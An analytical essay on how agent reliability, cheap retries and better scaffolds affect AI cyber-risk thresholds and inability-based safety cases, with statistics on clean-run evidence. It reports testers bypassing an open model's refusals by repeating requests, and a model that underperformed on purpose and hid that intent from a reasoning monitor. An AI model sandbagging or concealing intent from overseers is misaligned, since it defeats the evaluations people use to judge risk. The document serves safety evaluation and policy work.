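AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). On simulated networks, it was closer to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). AISI warns that the estimate doesn't predict how soon open models will match the larger jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

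The estimate compares models given the same number of attempts and the same token limits, but attackers also care about price. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. At those prices, an attacker could make 44 attempts with DeepSeek for the cost of one with Opus. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, at least one of the 44 would succeed 90% of the time. A weaker but cheaper model can therefore be as useful as a stronger one for work where failures don't matter.

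Better elicitation could also shorten the time defenders have to prepare. AISI made no special effort to elicit the open models' best performance, and thinks its results probably underestimate them slightly. At the 4.7-month doubling time AISI had measured for hacking, an open model four to seven months behind a closed one would have a time horizon 1.8 to 2.8 times shorter. In AISI's tests, a larger token budget lengthened one model's horizon about sixfold. If an open model gained as much, it could outperform a newer closed model tested at the smaller budget, though the closed model would also improve with a larger budget.

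The safeguards built into DeepSeek V4-Pro's weights gave little protection against retries. The model occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past these refusals by repeating the request a few times.

An open release can also affect the rules for closed models. OpenAI's framework lets it reduce its own safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first establish that the reduction wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

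### Putting a success rate into a threshold

A threshold could state the chance that a given type of user succeeds at a specific task within a set budget. For example, a developer might have to strengthen its safeguards if a novice with $5,000 had at least a 50% chance of stealing records from a specified company network. It would also have to specify how closely anyone was watching the network.

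Suppose that each attempt costs $100, so the budget allows 50 attempts, and that the novice can tell when one has worked. As before, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that someone notices a failure and ends the effort. The novice gets another attempt only after an unnoticed failure, which happens with probability r = (1 − p)(1 − d). The chance of success within n attempts is then:

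p × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

The table applies this formula to the agent in the opening example, before and after engineers reworked its scaffold.

| Chance that a failure is noticed | Before (1 in 30) | After (29 in 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | practically 100% |
| 10% | 26% | 99.7% |
| 100% | 3.3% | 96.7% |

If nobody notices failures, the agent is already over the 50% threshold before the rework, so better reliability doesn't change its status. If each failure has at least a 10% chance of being noticed, the rework takes the agent over the threshold. None of the current wording would distinguish these two settings.

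Budgets in money would be more informative than budgets in tokens, because they account for cheap models and many retries. But prices fall, so the developer would have to recalculate the result even if nobody improved the model or the scaffold.

### Margins and scheduled retests

A safety margin would require action before the measured success rate reached the threshold. OpenAI already does this informally. In its governance framework, it promises "appropriate safety margins", such as treating a model as over a threshold when the company can't rule that out. It gives no figure for how much future scaffolds might add to the success rate.

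A fixed number of percentage points would make a poor safety margin, because success on a long task can rise quickly. If a task consists of many independent steps, halving the error rate at each step changes the overall success rate to roughly its square root. An agent that succeeds 6% of the time would rise to about 25% after one halving and 50% after two. With a 50% threshold, a developer that wanted to allow for two halvings would have to act when the measured rate reached about 6%.

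Testers would need 47 runs without a success to be 95% confident that an agent's success rate is below that level. Those runs would total just under $8,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy. Choosing the margin is harder. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy included a sixfold buffer to allow for scaling up its models. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer, and that its methods could not predict such margins with confidence. Gains from scaffolds may be no easier to predict.

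Scheduled retests would replace some of that prediction with measurement. A developer could run its older models in each major new scaffold and repeat the tests that came closest to a threshold. Short intervals between tests have a drawback, because hurried testers may elicit less of a model's capability. In 2024, Anthropic ran three days over its three-month deadline to improve its elicitation, and then extended the interval to six months.

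Retesting an open-weight model after release can help warn defenders, but developers can't take back the weights. Developers therefore have to set the margin before release, and it should be larger than for a closed model because it also has to account for the scaffolds people will build over the following years.

### Objections to counting reliability

Under a threshold tied to a harmful task, an improvement counts as dangerous only if it raises some user's chance of success above the threshold. Rollback, retries and better tests therefore wouldn't automatically count, even though they make agents more dependable at everything. Because developers change their scaffolds constantly, they could limit the work by repeating dangerous-capability tests only when a scaffold clearly raised success on similar harmless tasks. This would still miss a scaffold built specifically for attacks, so it couldn't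 replace scheduled retests.

A developer could also game a precise rate by choosing an easy-to-pass budget, a weak scaffold or too few runs, then reporting a figure just below the threshold. A model might also lower its own score. Astra's accuracy on a test of dangerous knowledge fell from 85% to 69% when OpenAI instructed it to underperform. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, it hid its intention, and a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of the cases.

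A company under pressure can also exploit vague wording by deciding that two systems aren't "many". Anthropic defends flexible thresholds by arguing that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed them. A numerical trigger could leave room for that judgement if a success rate above it required stronger safeguards but a rate below it didn't count as proof that the model was safe. Outside testers could choose the tasks, and developers could report the top of the confidence interval instead of the average.

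Crossing a threshold requires safeguards, not a ban, and those safeguards can differ between users. This answers the strongest practical objection, which is that reliable bug-finding helps defenders more than attackers, so restricting it could leave software less secure. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for security professionals, with fewer blocks than the public versions, which refuse most hacking work. OpenAI likewise gave a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced hacking capabilities before extending access to other defenders.

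OpenAI warns that its safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, and a volunteer who maintains a small open-source project may find it harder to get approval than a large security company would. This arrangement works only while the developer controls access. Once a comparable open-weight model is available, attackers can use it without approval, and restrictions on the closed model mainly affect people who follow the rules. Defenders therefore benefit most from access in the months before open models catch up.

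## Safety cases that argue a model cannot do a harmful task

A developer that places its model below a risk threshold has to justify that judgement. The simplest way is to argue that the model can't cause the harm and so needs no special safeguards. The main evidence for this "inability argument" is a record of failed attempts. Reliability engineering is a particular problem here because, after the developer has made its case, a better scaffold can let the same model succeed at tasks it failed before.

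### The argument step by step

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) requires an inability argument to show that the model could not cause the harm even if anyone could download it and run it unmonitored. A red team, acting as the attacker, lists the ways users or the model itself could cause the harm. It then designs proxy tasks, which are safe tests that any model able to cause the harm in those ways should pass. The developer shows that the model fails these tests even after extra training on worked examples, and argues that it will keep failing while it is in use.

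Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work through the argument for hacking. The danger in their example is that a person with some technical knowledge but no expertise could use the model to attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. The developer has to show that a non-expert using the model still scores below the apprentice's level, and that the testers got the model's best performance.

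A better scaffold can break every step after the first.

| Step | What the developer has to show | How a better scaffold can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Which outcome is unacceptable | It can't |
| Threat models | The list covers the easiest routes to the harm | Retries and checks open a route to less skilled users |
| Proxy tasks | A model that fails them would fail the real task | The scaffold splits the real task into steps unlike the tests |
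| Pass mark | A model that scores below it gives no real help | Rare successes add up over many attempts |
| Results | The model scored below the mark | The same model scores above it in a new scaffold |
| Elicitation | The testers got the model's best performance | Someone else gets more out of the model |

The last step is the weakest because an attacker may know a method that the testers don't, or may invent one later. When attackers are sophisticated, Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep improving prompts, tools and scaffolds until the gains diminish, and ideally until no known method would predictably bring a large improvement. Clymer and colleagues accept that a red team will probably not find the best scaffold for a given task. They suggest that developers either show that the model is far from dangerous or follow progress in scaffolds and withdraw the model if necessary.

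The agent in the opening example would probably have failed ten runs in a row, so it could have passed through all six steps without anyone making an obvious mistake. Goemans and colleagues note that the claims in their template are either true or false, and they suggest attaching probabilities to them in future, for which a success rate would be a natural starting point.

### What a clean record proves

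If a model fails all n of its runs, testers can work out the highest success rate p that is still reasonably compatible with that record. At that rate, n failures in a row would happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If an agent fails all ten runs, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate, p, is 26%. (The earlier figure of 31% for the same record came from a two-sided interval, which allows 2.5% for error at each end.) An agent with a true success rate of 5% would fail all ten runs 60% of the time, but would succeed at least once in 100 independent attempts 99.4% of the time.

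| Runs without a success | Highest compatible success rate | Chance of a success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | practically 100% |
| 59 | 5% | 99.4% |
| 299 | 1% | 63% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10% |

The 299 clean runs needed to bound the rate at 1% would cost about $50,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy. A large developer can easily afford that, but outside testers may not have the time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that two outside organisations had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, and warn that limited access makes testers more likely to miss a dangerous capability. At 15.4 hours per run, a team with five days would have to keep 43 runs going at once to finish all 299.

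Even 299 test runs without a success give little assurance against someone who can retry with little effort and without being noticed. If the true success rate is 1%, an attacker who makes 299 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This is because the bound is set at the rate where all 299 attempts would fail only 5% of the time.

The testers therefore need many more runs than the attacker has attempts. To be 95% confident that an attacker with k attempts has at most a chance q of succeeding, they need

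n = k × ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q)

clean runs. For q = 5%, that is about 58 runs for every attempt the attacker can make.

Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over the whole period a model is in use. If malicious users made 1,000 attempts in that time, and any success caused a catastrophe, the success rate per attempt would have to stay below one in a million. Testers would need about three million test runs without a single success to show that. For harms like these, a developer has to explain why the model fails, for example by identifying a step it can't do, rather than rely on counting failures.

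### Estimating successes too rare to see

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to predict the results of many attempts from a few. The method assumes that each task has its own success rate, p, and that these rates follow a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape is set by two numbers. It fits this curve to the observed successes and failures, then averages 1 − (1 − p)^k over it to predict pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It also gives more attempts to the hardest tasks, because an easy task will almost certainly be solved at least once in 1,000 attempts whether its success rate is 25% or 75%.

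Kazdan and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, programming and harmful requests, using existing data with 10,000 attempts per problem. Its predictions came closest to the measured results. The most common older method, which extends a straight line on logarithmic axes, often predicted success rates above 100%.

The method has two weaknesses when used to argue that a model cannot do a task. If the model fails every attempt at every task, the best-fitting curve puts every success rate at practically zero, so the method predicts failure no matter how many attempts an attacker makes. It also assumes that attempts are independent. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude agents that reflect on their failures or use error messages to repair code, but many scaffolds raise success rates in these ways.

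Any such prediction also depends on an assumption that testers can't check from the data. With one run per task, for example, an agent that solves each task half of the time looks the same as one that always solves the same half of the tasks, even though retries would help only the first agent. Adding more tasks doesn't reveal the difference.

Singh and Singh (2026) proved in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that, with n attempts per task, pass@k is in general undetermined for any k above n, even with unlimited tasks. They applied this result to the 10,000-attempt data published by Brown and colleagues. With 16 attempts per problem, the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts was uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in one case and more than 2,600 in another. With 64 attempts per problem, the uncertainty on the mathematics problems shrank to about 3%.

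Singh and Singh also give a lower bound that needs no assumption about how the success rates vary. If testers are confident that at least a share *a* of tasks remains unsolved after *n* attempts each, then at least *a*^(*k*/*n*) remains unsolved after *k* attempts. For example, if at least 90% of tasks remain unsolved after 16 attempts, then at least 35% would remain unsolved after 160, but the bound falls to 0.14% after 1,000.

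#### Forecasting from near misses

A failed attempt can show how close a model came to succeeding. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so researchers can calculate how likely it is to produce a particular harmful answer without waiting for it to do so. The paper calls this probability the elicitation probability of a prompt.

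Jones and colleagues then forecast the most dangerous prompt in a large collection from a small sample. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict rare floods, suggests that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts should multiply the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10^−6 and the worst of 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, for 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for 100,000. In practice, they fit this relationship to the ten highest values in the sample.

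The researchers tested the forecasts on prompts asking for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 prompts for each. When they used samples of 900 prompts to forecast results for 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts of the worst prompt were that close, but some missed by so much that the average error was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

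In a smaller, more realistic test, the team sampled whole answers instead of calculating the probability of one fixed answer. The forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time.

This forecast is useful for a chatbot that will answer millions of similar questions, but harder to apply to an agent. A break-in can take hundreds of commands, each depending on how the target responded to the last, and nobody can directly calculate the probability that such a sequence succeeds. Jones and colleagues also assume that prompts in real use resemble those in the test, and they did not study attackers who adapt. The forecast covers more attempts of the same kind, but not better attempts made with a new scaffold, which changes what the model sees at every step.

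#### Breaking a rare success into likelier parts

Later methods estimate the probability of a rare outcome from the stages that lead to it. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use the model's internal activity to find unfinished answers that look likely to end in the rare outcome, and repeatedly shift their sampling budget towards them. Their estimates were more efficient and reliable than those from ordinary sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities as low as one in a billion, and describes dividing the event into levels and multiplying the probabilities of getting from each level to the next.

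Testers could estimate how often an agent completes a harmful task by measuring its success rate at each stage separately. Suppose an attack has four stages, and the agent passes each one 10% of the time. A full run succeeds once in 10,000 attempts on average, so 300 full runs would show no successes 97% of the time. If the testers instead started 100 runs at the beginning of each stage, they would see about ten successes per stage and could estimate the overall rate to within a factor of two or three. They would have to start the later runs from realistic positions, because an agent that reaches the third stage by itself may have left traces or missed information earlier.

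Testing by stages would also reveal that an agent with 300 consecutive failures could succeed dependably with the right scaffold. If the scaffold can recognise when a stage is complete and save the agent's position, the whole attack takes about 40 stage attempts on average.

Some methods can show that a model is able to do a task but can't show that it is unable to. For example, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) measures how likely a model is to reproduce text from its training data. A search through the model's most likely outputs proved that one passage had a probability of at least about 1%. The search used as much compute as 20 ordinary samples, which would probably have missed the passage. But it gives only a lower bound on the probability, and arguing that a model can't reproduce a passage requires an upper bound.

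### What a case that accounts for reliability would add

A better inability argument would state who the attacker is and how many attempts they can afford. Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that a novice who can afford 50 attempts has at most a 5% chance of stealing records from a company network. The evidence the developer needs depends heavily on how closely someone watches the network.

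| Chance that someone notices a failure and ends the effort | Highest acceptable success rate per attempt | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | about 2,900 |
| 10% | 0.5% | about 570 |
| 100% | 5% | 59 |

At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, the total ranges from about $10,000 to $490,000. A developer that assumes a watchful defender needs much less testing, but its safety case then covers only networks with such defenders.

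The safety case should also state whether the attacker has a verifier, meaning a way to tell when an attempt has worked. If they do, the testers should count the agent as successful when any permitted attempt succeeds. If they don't, as with many laboratory protocols, the testers should count only the result that the agent or the novice would have chosen. A developer that relies on the lack of a verifier has to consider whether somebody could build one.

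Partial progress helps explain why the agent fails. If its failures are scattered across many steps, retries could fix them, so even a long record of failure is weak evidence that the agent can't do the task. If every run stops at the same step, testers can start the agent just before that step and try it thousands of times. If each try costs a fiftieth of a full run, the 2,900 clean runs in the table would cost about $10,000. A better scaffold could still get the agent past the step by supplying a tool or information, but retries alone probably wouldn't.

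A margin for later scaffolds is harder to measure. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing easier versions of the harmful task, such as a simpler attack or one with part of the work already done. A model that fails these too is further from being dangerous than one that fails only the full task. Goemans and colleagues allow an evaluator to give an agent hints, which testers could use to imitate a future scaffold. If the agent still fails after an expert corrects its mistakes, software that catches the same mistakes probably won't be enough either. If the agent needs only a few corrections to succeed, the margin is small.

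The developer should also say in advance what would void the case, such as a clear rise in success on similar harmless tasks or a price cut that lets the novice afford 500 attempts instead of 50. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators also ask an independent red team for a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. That team would have a reason to look for a scaffold the developer had missed.

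### When the model can do the task

Once a model can dependably do a harmful task, its developer can no longer argue that it is unable to and needs a different argument. Clymer and colleagues explain the options by comparing a dangerous AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. An inability argument holds that the system isn't capable of causing the harm, just as an infant couldn't steal the diamond. A control argument holds that the system can't cause harm given the restrictions on it, like a robber in jail. A trustworthiness argument holds that the system could cause the harm but reliably won't, like a robber who never steals. They expect developers to rely first on control as models become more capable, and later on trustworthiness.

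Anthropic's 2026 documents show that it has partly moved from arguing that its models cannot do harmful tasks to relying on safeguards. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treats the model as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons, so its safety case there has to rest on safeguards. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic judges that the model has not crossed the threshold, but calls this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. On automated AI research, Anthropic still argues from inability, because the model remains well below the company's human engineers.

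Anthropic continues this reasoning in its Risk Reports. The first, from February 2026, explains that system cards assess what a model can do, while a Risk Report also examines security controls and the safeguards on the model's use. A highly capable model can therefore pose a low risk, but only if the safeguards work.

In a report published in August, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers, filters meant to block help with biological weapons, had been off for contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Testing how well the classifiers blocked harmful requests could not have revealed this. A developer whose safety case relies on safeguards has to show both that they work and that they cover all of the model's traffic.

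The August report also estimates marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds when similar models already exist. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praises this but finds it odd that hacking is not among the core threats. He also notes that nobody had requested an external review. Arguing from marginal risk gets easier as other models catch up, even while the total danger grows.

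OpenAI made the same change for hacking when it classified Astra as Critical. It said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws "with the right tools and access", so the classification covers the model combined with a good scaffold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes layers of protection: isolated test environments during research, close monitoring of internal use, and safeguards against misuse after release. If one layer misses 5% of attacks and a second, independent layer misses 5% of those, one attack in 400 gets through, compared with one in 20 if either layer is switched off.

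The statistics of runs without failures also apply to safeguards. If a red team fails to get past the safeguards in 299 attempts, the true success rate could still be 1%. Banning users after failed attempts helps, but not if someone has stolen the model's weights.

Limiting access reduces the number of people who can attempt a harmful task. Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of its large gain in capabilities, and instead gave it to a small group of partners for defensive security work. The model had finished "The Last Ones" in only 3 of 10 attempts, so Anthropic restricted access without waiting for reliable success on that range.

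Outside defences can make an attack fail even when the agent makes no mistakes. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) describes a "defender's window", a limited period in which defenders can use advanced AI to strengthen their systems before attackers everywhere have similar tools. A safety case that relies on this window needs evidence that defenders are fixing their systems. The case also holds only temporarily, because open-weight models are only months behind.

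### Cases that expire

No finite set of tests can rule out a future scaffold that would enable a model to do the harmful task, and this is the most serious objection to inability arguments. A developer can respond by claiming only that the model will be harmless until a given date, and then testing it again.

Engineers in other industries already keep a safety case up to date from the start of development until they decommission the system. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Clymer and colleagues propose that each AI safety case cover a fixed "deployment window", with a new assessment before any extension. Auditors would monitor the system during the window and withdraw approval if the safety argument no longer held.

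How long a safety case stays valid depends on how fast scaffolds improve. Suppose testers have shown that a model's success rate is below 0.1%, the acceptable limit is 0.5%, and better scaffolds double the rate every four months (an invented figure). The rate could reach the limit in about nine months, so the developer would have to finish its new tests before then. Because a sudden breakthrough could raise the rate faster than the average suggests, the case also needs conditions that void it early.

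Goemans and colleagues add two documents to the safety case. A revision protocol explains how the developer will update the argument when circumstances change, and an emergency protocol explains how it will take the model offline. They note that this could fail because harm may come faster than anyone can respond, or because a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. An expiry date that automatically ends the model's approval helps with the second problem, because the company must then justify keeping the model in use and a regulator no longer has to justify withdrawing it.

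Repeated assessment can also find what a hurried test missed. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites this as a reason to release models in stages and renew their authorisation regularly. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) would start assessment earlier, with developers preparing structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and expects its guidelines to change.

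A developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, so the safety case has to hold for as long as people might use the model. Suppose better scaffolds double the model's success rate on the harmful task every four months. Over three years, the rate would rise 512-fold. To keep it below 0.5% for those three years, testers would have to show that it was below 0.001% at release, which would take about 300,000 runs without a single success. A developer that plans to release the weights therefore needs a model that fails even much easier versions of the task.
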